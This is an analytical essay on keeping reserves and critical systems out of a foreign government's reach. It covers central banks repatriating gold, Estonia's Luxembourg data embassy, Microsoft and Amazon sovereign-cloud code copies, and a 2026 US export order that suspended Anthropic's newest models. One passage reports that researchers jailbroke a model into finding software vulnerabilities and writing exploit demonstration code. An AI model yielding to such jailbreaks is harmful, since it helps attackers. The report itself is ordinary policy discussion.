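Since Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022, the central banks of India, France and the Netherlands have moved gold out of foreign vaults. India shipped bars home, saying it had room for them there. France sold its bars in New York and bought the same weight in Europe, which it called a technical upgrade. The Netherlands cited geopolitical unrest. It shipped some bars to London, and sold others and bought replacements there.

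### India ships its gold home

The Reserve Bank of India kept 55% of its gold abroad in March 2023 and 22% in March 2026, according to the Financial Times' *Central banks repatriate gold as global insecurity rises*. The bank's *Half Yearly Report on Management of Foreign Exchange Reserves* (2026) puts the total that month at 880.5 tonnes. About 680 tonnes were in India, 198 tonnes were with the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, and 2.8 tonnes were gold deposits, presumably with banks that owe India the metal.

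India brought home 107 tonnes of gold in the year to March 2024, 104 tonnes the next year and 168 tonnes the year after that, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI shifts more gold to domestic vaults*. The total of 379 tonnes is more than Germany took from New York in its whole programme, but it overstates how much India withdrew from its two custodians. Infinity Compliance's *RBI accelerates gold repatriation as global trust wanes* puts the gold held in India in March 2023 at 301 tonnes, or 37% of the country's reserves. That implies the custodians held about 440 tonnes then, and their holding has since fallen by roughly 240 tonnes. The other 140 tonnes or so came from new purchases and from gold deposits that India ran down.

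Ash, research director of the dealer BullionVault, says in *Gold Rush from London?* (2026) that India bought gold in London and flew it home, which he thinks is closer to shopping than to repatriation. He is right about part of the increase in gold held in India, but India's holdings in foreign vaults also fell by 240 tonnes, which is repatriation.

Shaktikanta Das, then governor of the Reserve Bank, said in June 2024 that the bank had moved gold from Britain because India had enough storage capacity at home, and that nobody should read more into it. Infinity Compliance instead links the shipments to the freezes of Russia's and Afghanistan's reserves. The timing fits that explanation, though it is not the Reserve Bank's own, and India has reason to worry about sanctions because it has kept trading with Russia.

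If India did fear a freeze, it has protected only a small part of its reserves. Gold made up 16.7% of them in March 2026, so the bars in India were worth about 13% of the total. Foreign currency made up another 80%, or $552 billion, nearly all of it held in securities and deposits with other central banks and foreign commercial banks. Governments acting together could still freeze much of that money.

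Those currency assets also make it easier for India to keep gold at home, because it could sell bonds before turning to its gold. This weakens the usual objection that gold at home is harder to use, which the economist Barry Eichengreen repeats in an article on interest.co.nz.

### France sells in New York and buys in Europe

In mid-2025 the Banque de France still had 129 tonnes of gold in New York, about 5% of its 2,437 tonnes. The bars did not meet the London market's standard. The bank had been replacing or upgrading such bars since 2005, and an internal control report in 2024 recommended dealing with the rest (*Rapport annuel 2025 presentation*, 2026). The bank could have shipped the bars to Europe and had them recast, as Germany did with some of its own, but said it preferred to avoid a "lengthy and risky logistical operation" (Banque de France, 2026).

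In a replacement of this kind, the central bank sells a batch of bars in New York, where the buyer takes ownership and can either leave the bars or collect them. The central bank then buys the same weight of standard bars in Europe and puts them in its own vault. No French gold had to cross the Atlantic. As with the repayment to Belgium in 1944, the weight of fine gold had to match, but the bars could be different.

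The main danger is that the price rises between the sale and the purchase, so that the money buys less gold than the bank sold. France spread the exchange over 26 operations between July 2025 and January 2026, averaging about five tonnes each, which would have kept any one loss small. The method also requires buyers for gold in New York. If many depositors tried to leave at once, the price there would fall below the price in Europe, and each of them would get back less gold than it had sold. France was lucky because fear of tariffs had, according to the Financial Times, pushed the American price above the European one.

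Press reports give different figures for France's gain. The Banque de France recorded gains of €11 billion for 2025 and €1.8 billion for January 2026, a total of €12.8 billion. The Financial Times reports only the 2025 amount, while The Northern Miner's *France pulls last gold held in US for $15B gain* rounds the total to €13 billion.

The exchange produced this gain without changing the volume or total value of France's reserves, as the Banque de France's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) confirms. The bank sold the old bars for much more than their cost in its accounts, then bought the new ones at the current market price. At the end-2025 price, 129 tonnes of gold were worth about €15 billion, so the gain was most of what the bars sold for. The American price premium that the Financial Times mentions can explain only a small part of it.

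The sale improved the bank's annual result, which went from a loss of €7.7 billion in 2024 to a profit of €8.1 billion in 2025. That may have made the timing attractive, although the policy of upgrading the bars was twenty years old by then.

The policy explains why France replaced the bars, but not why it put the new ones in Paris. The governor, François Villeroy de Galhau, said this choice was "not politically motivated" and that the better bars were trading on a European market, according to The Northern Miner. His answer is reasonable, since it would have been odd to ship new bars to New York. With the new bars in Paris, all of France's gold is now held at home.

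OMFIF argues that a country that repatriates its gold still depends on a single country, now its own. France repaid Belgium with gold that had been safe from Germany because it was in New York, where France no longer has a reserve.

### The Netherlands combines the two methods

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, first brought gold home from New York in 2014. It moved 122.5 tonnes, according to Central Banking's *Netherlands Bank moves 122.5 tonnes of gold from New York to Amsterdam*. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch bring 120 tonnes of gold back to Amsterdam from New York* (2014) reports that the gold travelled by ship after months of secret preparation. DNB said at the time that it wanted a better spread of its gold and hoped to increase public confidence.

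Between March and August 2026, the Netherlands moved about 86 tonnes of gold from New York and Ottawa to London. Its total reserves stayed at 612.4 tonnes, and the share held at home did not change.

| Place | Before the 2014 move | Before the 2026 move | After the 2026 move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 11% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| London | 18% | 18.1% | 32.1% |
| New York | 51% | 31.3% | 18.5% |
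| Ottawa | 20% | 19.7% | 18.5% |

DNB (2026) cited "increasing geopolitical unrest" and said it wanted to be better prepared for severe crises. It explained that gold in London is the easiest in the world to trade, and that it could not use gold in New York or Ottawa as quickly.

DNB replaced about 59 tonnes as France did, by selling gold in New York and buying standard bars, in this case in London. It also shipped about 27 tonnes from North America to its vault at Zeist, in the Netherlands, and sent a similar amount in standard bars from Zeist to London. It didn't need to melt any bars, because those not accepted in London could stay in Zeist.

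DNB also wanted practice with both methods, which it said would help if it had to move gold again in a crisis and one of them was impossible. A war at sea or closed airspace could stop shipments while the market stayed open, and a market panic could stop trading while shipments were still possible. However, an American freeze on Dutch gold would stop both, because the New York Fed could neither release the bars nor transfer them to a buyer. The practice is useful only if DNB moves gold before a freeze, or moves gold that the freeze does not cover.

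The Fortune headline on Pringle (2026), *As U.S. Treasury intervened in the bond market, the Netherlands rushed 86*, is misleading. The move took six months, and DNB announced it only afterwards. Some of the gold came from Canada, and the 59 tonnes that DNB sold in New York did not have to leave the building.

### How many central banks are moving gold

The World Gold Council, an industry body that represents gold miners, surveys central banks every year with the polling firm YouGov. For the 2026 edition, 76 central banks replied between 5 February and 19 May, three more than the year before (World Gold Council, *Central banks set to step up gold buying over the next year*, 2026). Of these, 58 were in emerging and developing economies and 18 in advanced ones (World Gold Council, *Strategic considerations in gold reserves management*).

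Nine per cent of the central banks said they had increased domestic storage over the previous 12 months, and 10% said they had diversified storage abroad. The two figures total 19%, up from 7% a year earlier. If every bank answered the question and none chose both options, the number rose from about five to about 14. For the coming year, 7% planned to store more at home and 9% to diversify abroad.

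These numbers are small, and the central banks that reply may not be typical. In 2025 just under half of those contacted took part, and they could skip any question, as the World Gold Council notes in its account of that year's methods. The survey also had no question about where repatriated gold had come from, according to Kitco News' *More central banks signal plans to increase gold holdings, WGC survey shows* (2026), so it can't show how many central banks took gold out of New York.

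The share of respondents storing gold at the Bank of England fell from 64% in 2025 to 57% in 2026, and the share using the New York Fed fell from 17% to 14%. The Financial Times presented this as central banks removing gold from London and New York. Ash disagrees, and has the stronger argument about London. London's 57% was higher than in 2022, 2023 or 2024, and New York's 14% was within its 2021–2024 range of 10% to 15%. The 2025 survey was unusual because only 8% of respondents declined to say where their gold was, compared with 21% to 29% in 2021–2024 and 20% in 2026.

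Vault figures are better evidence here than the survey. The Bank of England held 8.6% more gold at the end of May 2026 than a year earlier. Foreign official gold in the United States fell by 2% between the end of 2024 and April 2026, probably in large part because of the French sale. Both figures are in the Financial Times' own article.

Ash also points out that 17% of respondents to the first survey, in 2018, had recently increased domestic storage, nearly twice the share in 2026. The largest increase since last year is in the number of central banks spreading their gold among foreign vaults. Hong Kong and Singapore are trying to attract some of this business.

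New York's share of the world's official gold has fallen from 30% in 2005 to barely 20%, Eichengreen writes in Project Syndicate's *Gold's Grim Message*. Part of that fall is due to China and other large buyers, which have added a lot of gold to the world total and kept most of it elsewhere. This lowers New York's share even if no depositor withdraws any gold.

### Whether a move out of New York means distrust

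Many observers took the French and Dutch moves as a judgement on the United States. Rhona O'Connell, an analyst at the financial firm StoneX, attributes them to a rising perceived risk of sanctions and seizure, according to Kitco News' *Central bank gold moves are about repatriation, not liquidation* (2026). In Xinhua's *European gold shifts spotlight concerns over U.S. financial credibility* (2026), Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, calls measures to make gold reserves easier to trade "not normal behavior" for institutions as cautious as central banks, and a strong signal about trust and America's reputation. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, has a reason to favour this view, but that does not weaken Donovan's argument.

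In November 2026 the Federal Reserve economist Colin Weiss tested this reading by looking at what else the central banks owned. A central bank that fears American sanctions has reason to cut its dollar assets as well as its gold in New York, because the US government can freeze both. Russia and Turkey reduced their dollars. Hoffman (2026), in *Gold reserve repatriations don't mean central banks are de-dollarizing*, quotes Weiss's findings for the three European countries:

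| Country | Gold moved out of the United States | Dollar share of currency reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | about one-fifth, 2013–2017 | around 90% at the time, still above 80% |
| Netherlands | about two-fifths, 2014 | 83%, with little change at the time |
| Netherlands | about two-fifths, 2026 | down 10 percentage points, but still most of the total |
| France | all of it, 2025–2026 | steady at 60% |

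Weiss concludes that for these central banks the economic benefits of dollar assets appear to outweigh any potential drawbacks. An earlier paper, Weiss (2025), in *De-Dollarization?*, similarly found that countries buying gold were generally not abandoning the dollar, apart from a few prominent cases.

The dollar's share fell in both the Netherlands and France, which complicates the conclusion slightly, but neither fall looks like a flight from the dollar. The Dutch share fell while the gold was moving. It had also dropped to nearly 50% in 2018 and then recovered, so the latest fall may be temporary too. The Banque de France's accounts put dollars at 49% of its foreign-currency assets in both 2024 and 2025, but that total includes claims on the IMF. Without those claims, the share was about 60% at the end of 2025, roughly three points lower than a year before.

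Weiss's evidence makes it very unlikely that France, Germany or the Netherlands expected the United States to freeze their reserves. France had perhaps €18 billion in dollar assets, more than its gold in New York was worth, so moving only the gold would have made little sense if it expected a freeze. But the evidence fits milder distrust quite well. A central bank that is only slightly worried will move its gold and keep its dollar bonds, because no other bond market is as large, while London is a better gold market than New York and moving there costs little.

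Tradability alone does not seem to explain the Dutch move. About 78 of the 86 tonnes came from New York and only seven or so from Ottawa, although New York, unlike Ottawa, is a major gold market. If DNB had cared only about selling quickly, it might have emptied Ottawa first. The simplest explanation is that it also thought it had too much gold in the United States, as it more or less said when it called the new distribution more balanced. It may also have mattered that buyers for gold are easier to find in New York than in Ottawa.

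DNB insisted that it has "excellent relationships" with the New York Fed and the Bank of Canada (Thiffault 2026, *DNB moves North America-held gold, citing ‘geopolitical unrest’*). This tells us little, because a depositor that still has about 113 tonnes in each country would say so in any case. The amount it left there is more informative, because a depositor that expected to be refused its gold would have cut each country's share below 18.5%.

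Other central banks also still trust New York as a place to store gold. *Where in the World Is All That Gold Stored?* (Nelson, 2026) reports that Germany and Italy have no plans to bring their gold home. Poland wants to split its gold evenly between Warsaw, New York and London. Turkey withdrew gold from London but later rebuilt much of that holding.

Moving gold can do political damage whatever the motive. France said it had replaced some substandard bars, but newspapers around the world reported that it had pulled its gold out of America. Ross Norman, a veteran gold trader quoted in the Financial Times, sees "a degree of political theatre" in where countries keep their gold. A central bank that knows this may put off a sensible move until it is too late, for fear of offending its custodian.

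The developer of an AI model could avoid some of this embarrassment, because it can give a copy of the weights to a new custodian without taking anything from the old one. But leaving a custodian altogether would be harder than with gold. Once DNB had sold its bars in New York, it no longer depended on the New York Fed for them. A custodian of weights can promise to delete its copy, but the developer has no reliable way to check that the custodian hasn't kept another.

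## State data and source code kept in another country: Estonia, Microsoft and Amazon

Estonia keeps copies of its most important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which has agreed to treat the contents as legally inviolable. Estonia calls this a data embassy. Microsoft and Amazon have promised European customers some similar protection using copies of source code, the text programmers write to build and repair software. Unlike a depositor of gold, Estonia and the two companies can go on using the originals at home.

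### Estonia's registers in Luxembourg

Estonia runs its public services on computers, so an attack that destroyed its main servers could leave officials unable to look up who owns a company or who has earned a pension. In 2019, Euronews described Estonia's data embassy as a room of servers holding the data that the government and core public services would need to keep running. According to GovInsider, Estonia planned to copy ten priority databases there, including the treasury's information system, the business and pensions insurance registers, and the identity documents database. It also planned to keep the servers' exact location secret.

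Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept* explains that Luxembourg had state-owned data centres designed to keep working through unplanned faults, which Estonia lacked. Luxembourg was also a trusted ally willing to bar its own officials from the data. It had a commercial reason to keep its word, because it wanted to become a centre of digital trust for Europe and Estonia was the first foreign state to put a data centre there. Monaco opened one there in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

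The two prime ministers signed the agreement on 20 June 2017. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017), the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament, contains the full text. Its main terms are:

- No Luxembourg official, including police and soldiers, may enter the rooms without Estonia's approval. The agreement presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency.
- Nobody may search or requisition the rooms or the data, or seize them to enforce a judgment. Estonia owns the machines, which are immune from legal process.
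- Luxembourg must guard the rooms as well as it guards its own.
- Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them.
- Either country may end the agreement with 24 months' notice.

Luxembourg's government told its parliament that Estonia's data centre there is not legally an embassy and that the convention on diplomatic relations does not apply to it. Staff get no personal immunity, and Luxembourg's own law fills any gaps left by international and EU law. Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, therefore overstated Estonia's legal position when he told Euronews that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction".

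Even so, the agreement protects Estonia more than central bank immunity protects a depositor of gold. Immunity mainly stops courts and creditors, while the agreement also binds the host government. If Luxembourg cut Estonia off from its own registers, as the United States cut off Afghanistan's central bank from its reserves, Luxembourg would plainly breach the ban on restricting communications.

If Luxembourg breached the agreement, Estonia could take it to arbitration, but this would be slow. Each country has two months to name an arbitrator, and those two then choose a third from another country. A government that had just lost its servers would need its data within hours. In practice, Estonia depends on Luxembourg's goodwill, much as Germany depends on the US government's for its gold in New York.

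The agreement also partly deals with whose instructions the custodian should follow, the question that kept Venezuela's gold in London. After the agreement ends, Luxembourg may hand the data and machines only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect them like its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia comes forward. But the agreement has no rule for choosing between two claimants. If an invader installed a government in Tallinn and the old one went into exile, Luxembourg would have to decide which government represented Estonia.

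### Keeping the copies current

Unlike a gold bar, a copy of a business register needs updates, because last year's copy would list companies that have since closed and leave out new ones. The agreement sets no timetable for updating the copies and does not require anyone to test them, so Estonia has to do both on its own initiative. The agreement does protect the ways Estonia can send updates. Estonia can use the network, and if a breakdown interrupts the connection, Luxembourg must give the data centre the same priority as a diplomatic mission. Estonia can also send a courier with a disk.

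Estonia is not publicly known to have had to run its government from Luxembourg in an emergency, so Ukraine is a better test of keeping state data abroad. When Russia invaded in 2022, Microsoft helped move Ukraine's critical data and services to its data centres across Europe, out of range of missiles. Microsoft says this kept Ukraine's digital services running, though it tells the story to promote its own business. The example still shows that data is easier than gold to move during a war. Belgium had needed months to get its gold out, while Ukraine needed only a working connection and a willing host. Leaving the move so late was still a gamble, because a first strike on the servers could have destroyed the only copies.

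### Microsoft's promised copy in Switzerland

In April 2025, during a trade dispute between the United States and the EU, Microsoft promised its European cloud customers that it would fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. If it lost, European partners would keep the services running. To make this possible, Microsoft would store back-up copies of its code in "a secure repository in Switzerland" and give the partners the legal rights to use it.

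This is close to ordinary software escrow, but the condition for release is narrow. Microsoft promises to contest an order from any government, while the plan for the partners refers only to a court-ordered suspension. If the US government ordered Microsoft to suspend service and no court had yet ruled, the partners might not be entitled to use the code. Microsoft would presumably sue, and if it lost, the partners could take over. But European customers could be without service in the meantime, unless a judge put the order on hold.

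By the spring of 2026 Microsoft had kept some of these promises. *One year on*, by two Microsoft executives (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel 2026), reports that the company's contracts with European national governments and the European Commission now included the duty to go to court. Microsoft had also set up a partnership for crises with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP. *One year on* does not mention the Swiss repository. Two months earlier, Microsoft (2026) had still written that it "will store" the code there. It may have stored the code since and, for security reasons, not announced it, but customers have no public evidence that the copy exists.

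Microsoft also has not named an operator for the repository. If Microsoft or one of its subsidiaries held the code, a US court could order it not to give the partners access. An independent Swiss company with standing instructions to release the code would be harder to stop, though the US government could threaten it with sanctions.

The partners would also need computers to run the code. Delos in Germany and Bleu, a French joint venture of Capgemini and Orange, were set up to offer Microsoft's services from data centres under local control. Microsoft said it was already making continuity arrangements with them. It promised only to "pursue arrangements" for its own public cloud, which it expected to occupy more than 200 European data centres by 2027. A partner that had the code would still need the right to enter those buildings and enough engineers to run them.

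Customers who mainly want AI may find another Microsoft product more useful than the source code stored in Switzerland. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*, reports that customers can now run AI offline on their own hardware, so they would already have the model and the machines if a dispute began. However, this helps only with the models that Microsoft offers in this form.

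### Amazon's separate cloud in Germany

Amazon has instead built a second cloud. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), opened the European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. It has its own buildings, networks, billing and user accounts, and only people living in the EU operate it. AWS designed it to run indefinitely if cut off from the rest of the company, including in "a military or geopolitical crisis", according to AWS's *Design goals*.

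Staff cut off from headquarters also need to be able to repair the software. Amazon said in *AWS unveils new sovereign controls and governance structure* (June 2025) that authorised EU-resident employees would have "independent access" to a replica of the source code needed to maintain the services. Its launch announcement, *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026), is slightly narrower. It grants the access "in exceptional cases", but doesn't define those cases or name who decides what counts as one.

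The replica is also missing from the contract's addendum on the sovereign cloud. There, AWS (2025) commits to having qualified staff in the EU who can run the services without help from outside. It also promises 12 months' notice before closing the cloud, unless the law requires it to close sooner. AWS could argue that this exception covers an order from the US government, which is the kind of event that worries European customers most.

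| | Estonia | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner copies | Ten priority databases | Its code | Code needed to maintain the European cloud |
| Who holds the copy | Estonia, in a Luxembourg state data centre | Not announced | Amazon, which has not said which of its companies |
| When someone may use it | When Estonia decides | When a court makes Microsoft suspend services | In "exceptional cases" |
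| Who would run it | Estonia | European partners | Amazon's EU-resident staff |
| State of the plan | In operation | Still a promise in early 2026 | Cloud open since January 2026; use of the replica not reported |

Amazon's plan is more practical than Microsoft's because the people who would use the code already run the machines. But they don't write most of the software, and AWS's *Design approach* states that its global teams will continue to develop the services. An American AWS engineer who works on one of these services wrote that nobody in the US can see what is happening inside the European cloud, so they have to "play telephone" with a colleague there. Problems that once took a day or two to fix can now take a month, according to InfoQ's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud amid Questions about U.S. Legal Jurisdiction* (2026). If the Americans had to stop helping, the Europeans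 would have to repair code that other people wrote, and they would get no new versions of it.

AWS could find out how serious this is by disconnecting the European cloud for a few weeks and making its staff fix real faults using only the replica. That test would be much more convincing than another description of the design. In *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch*, CCS Insight welcomes Amazon's promises of independence partly because outsiders can test and challenge them.

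### Whether a subsidiary can defy its parent

The main objection to Amazon's sovereign cloud is that its German parent company and three German subsidiaries all ultimately belong to Amazon in the United States. Dario Maisto, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, grants that the separate company gives some legal insulation, but calls American ownership "an important limitation" to its immunity from US law (quoted in Robinson, 2026, *AWS parades orgs that took up its offer for Euro Sovereign Cloud*).

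Critics are usually thinking of the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even if the data is stored abroad. Microsoft executives admitted under oath to the French Senate in June 2025 that they could not guarantee to protect French citizens' data from such demands, according to PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns*.

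Both companies reply that this rarely happens. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that since AWS began reporting such disclosures in 2020, it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. AWS also says it has no technical means of reading much of what customers store. Microsoft says that 0.008% of all the demands it receives lead it to disclose a foreign business customer's content to US law enforcement. It points out that US authorities need a warrant or court order, and that a company can challenge one that conflicts with foreign law.

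These answers deal well with secrecy, especially for customers who encrypt their data and keep the keys, but they don't address losing the service. To shut down a cloud in Europe, the US government would more likely use sanctions or export controls, as it did to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and encryption doesn't protect against that. InfoQ quotes Sebastian Vogelsang, who asked AWS what would prevent a "remote kill switch" if the company or the US government wanted the European cloud disabled.

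AWS says its European cloud has no critical dependencies outside the EU, which is a partial answer. If so, nobody in Seattle can simply turn it off, but Amazon could still tell its managers in Germany to do so. Those managers must obey EU law and act in the interest of their own company, and Amazon has given them and an advisory board additional rights in that company's articles of association. AWS promises 12 months' notice of most important changes to the articles, but again not if the law requires a change. Three of the advisory board's five members are Amazon employees.

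The managers' response would probably depend on the German government. The machines and staff are in Germany, where American courts can't send anyone to shut down the servers. If Germany ordered the cloud to stay on, its managers would have a legal reason to refuse Amazon's instruction, and Amazon could tell Washington that it had tried. Without such an order, the managers would probably have little reason to defy their employer. A European law telling local managers to ignore shutdown orders from a parent company under foreign pressure would serve a similar purpose to Belgium's 1940 decree on officials in occupied territory.

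Independent ownership would help more. Two Chinese companies run AWS's services in China, as InfoQ notes. In France, Google's software runs at S3NS, which is mostly owned by the French defence company Thales. Maisto considers this arrangement much better protected, although no court has tested it and Google still has a minority share. Microsoft replies that the CLOUD Act also applies to foreign companies that do business in the United States. This is true, but a company like Thales could decide to risk its American business, whereas a wholly owned subsidiary can't leave its parent.

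Customers disagree about how much this matters. Schufa, a German credit bureau with financial data on more than 69 million people, has put a new scoring system on Amazon's European cloud. Airbus is moving 70 critical applications from AWS to the French provider Scaleway to keep them away from US law, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Airbus moves critical apps off AWS to a French cloud*.

A country that depends on a foreign AI model is more like a cloud customer such as Airbus or Schufa than like Estonia. Estonia owns its registers and the machines in Luxembourg, so it can start using the copy at any time. A cloud customer owns its data but not the software it needs to use that data. After a shutdown, Microsoft or Amazon would still have the code, but a hospital in Essen could not use it. The hospital would need an organisation in Europe that had a current copy, machines to run it on and engineers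 who understood it, and that was willing to act when the owner had been told to stop.

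## The June 2026 order that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's strongest models

In June 2026, real customers faced a problem similar to that of the imaginary hospital in Essen. The US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop foreigners from using its two newest and most capable models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and customers abroad waited almost three weeks for the first to return.

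### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic had first shown its Mythos model in April. It was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company did not offer it to the public. About 50 organisations got a version, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could repair their own code before attackers had anything similar. On 2 June Anthropic extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* names France and Germany among the countries.

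Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model, but the agency could not yet use it. An ENISA official confirmed this after Anthropic met the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two sides still had to agree on terms.

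On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for organisations that already had Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

The order came three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes a copy that Bloomberg had seen. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real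 time, so it cut Americans off from both models too, though its older models remained available.

Lutnick's letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes, but it did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

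Anthropic replied that this was not unusual. In its tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that publishes model weights. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government published no evidence that it was worse than Anthropic said. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre later agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

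The order may not have been aimed at foreign countries. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, from an association of privacy professionals, argues that officials worried about safety probably used export controls because no other legal tool was immediately available. It notes that the models became unavailable in the United States as well as in France and Japan. This reading of the motive is plausible, but it doesn't help a country that depends on the models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defence think tank, concludes that allied users can lose a leading model overnight if the United States wishes.

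### Who got access back, and what the shutdown cost

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), these were major US firms and government agencies, and their foreign employees could use it too. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement altogether, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic brought Fable 5 back worldwide the next day.

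Foreign users of Mythos 5 waited longer. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its partners abroad. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got the model only in September, three months after the first selected partners. The order explains only part of that delay, because the two sides also spent months arguing about what kind of access ENISA would have. By September Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, in the trade publication Techzine, cites an insider who said Britain's AI testing institute had not received Mythos 5.1 either.

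Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the damage. Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people, but they had only had it for three days and could go back to an older one. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software were worse off. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned them to look for internal tools and automated systems that still sent requests to the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted" by the loss. However, foreign organisations in Project Glasswing presumably still had Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models.

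The timing limited the damage. If the order had come a year after the launch, many more organisations would have built the model into their work, and fewer would have kept an alternative ready.

A second American developer would have been a poor backup. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A customer with contracts at both companies could have lost access to the newest model from each, much as Russia lost access to its reserves in several countries at once.

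### What US law says about sending weights abroad

American export rules cover software and technology as well as goods, and they follow an American item after it has left the country. Depending on the item and the destination, a company may need a licence for any of four things:

- sending the item out of the United States (an export);
- sending it from one foreign country to another (a re-export);
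- giving it to a new user, or putting it to a new use, within a foreign country (an in-country transfer);
- revealing it to a foreign national inside the United States (a deemed export).

The June order covered all of them, as the security news site HEAL Security sets out.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a general rule that would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with exceptions for some allies. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department said it would not enforce it. So when Fable 5 came out, no general rule in force specifically required a licence to export such weights.

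The department can still require a single company to get a licence for a particular activity by sending it an "is informed" letter. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), using one for an AI model and access to it was unprecedented.

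The Commerce Department can impose a control much more quickly by letter than by rule. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), Rep. Liccardo asked whether the department would extend the control to other developers and, if so, whether it would consult other agencies and the public, as the law requires for general controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

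Lawyers disagree about whether the order was legal. A foreign customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this is probably not an export, because the rules traditionally concern handing over the technology itself, such as source code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside them. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the government's side, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and are meant for things like a model that could help foreigners carry out cyberattacks. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, apparently before any court had ruled on it.

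The critics' argument weakens the case for placing copies abroad. If the law is about handing over the technology itself, sending the weights to a foreign custodian is a much clearer export than answering a customer's question. A court could find that the June order went too far in restricting access and still uphold it for weights.

Since 2020, storing technology abroad has generally not counted as an export under the rules if it stays encrypted from end to end and nobody else has the means to decrypt it. This does not apply to storage in Russia or a group of countries under arms embargoes. A developer could therefore probably keep an encrypted copy in Luxembourg without a licence. But the rules treat handing over the key like handing over the technology, so the US government could still intervene when someone needed to decrypt the copy.

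The law has also become less clear. In June the Trump administration issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for releasing advanced models, but by October it had not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the framework would bar developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### What a copy abroad would have changed

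Whether a foreign copy of Fable 5 would have kept working in June depends mainly on who held it and who was running it.

| Where the copy is | Did the order's terms cover it? | Could the US have stopped its use? |
|---|---|---|
| On foreign servers run by the developer | Yes | Yes, unless the host state intervened |
| With a foreign licensee that runs it | Passing it on, yes; the licensee's own continued use, unclear | Probably, if the licensee needs American business |
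| In escrow with a third party | Yes, because release is a transfer | Probably, unless the host state ordered the release |
| Openly published | No | No, though it could make copies harder to get |

Copies on the developer's own foreign servers would have made no difference, because the order applied to the company and to foreign users wherever they were. Anthropic also sells its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have data centres in many countries, and Fable 5 disappeared from those too. A host government could have ordered that the servers stay on, as Germany might do for Amazon's European cloud, but it would have needed people on site who could run the model against their employer's wishes.

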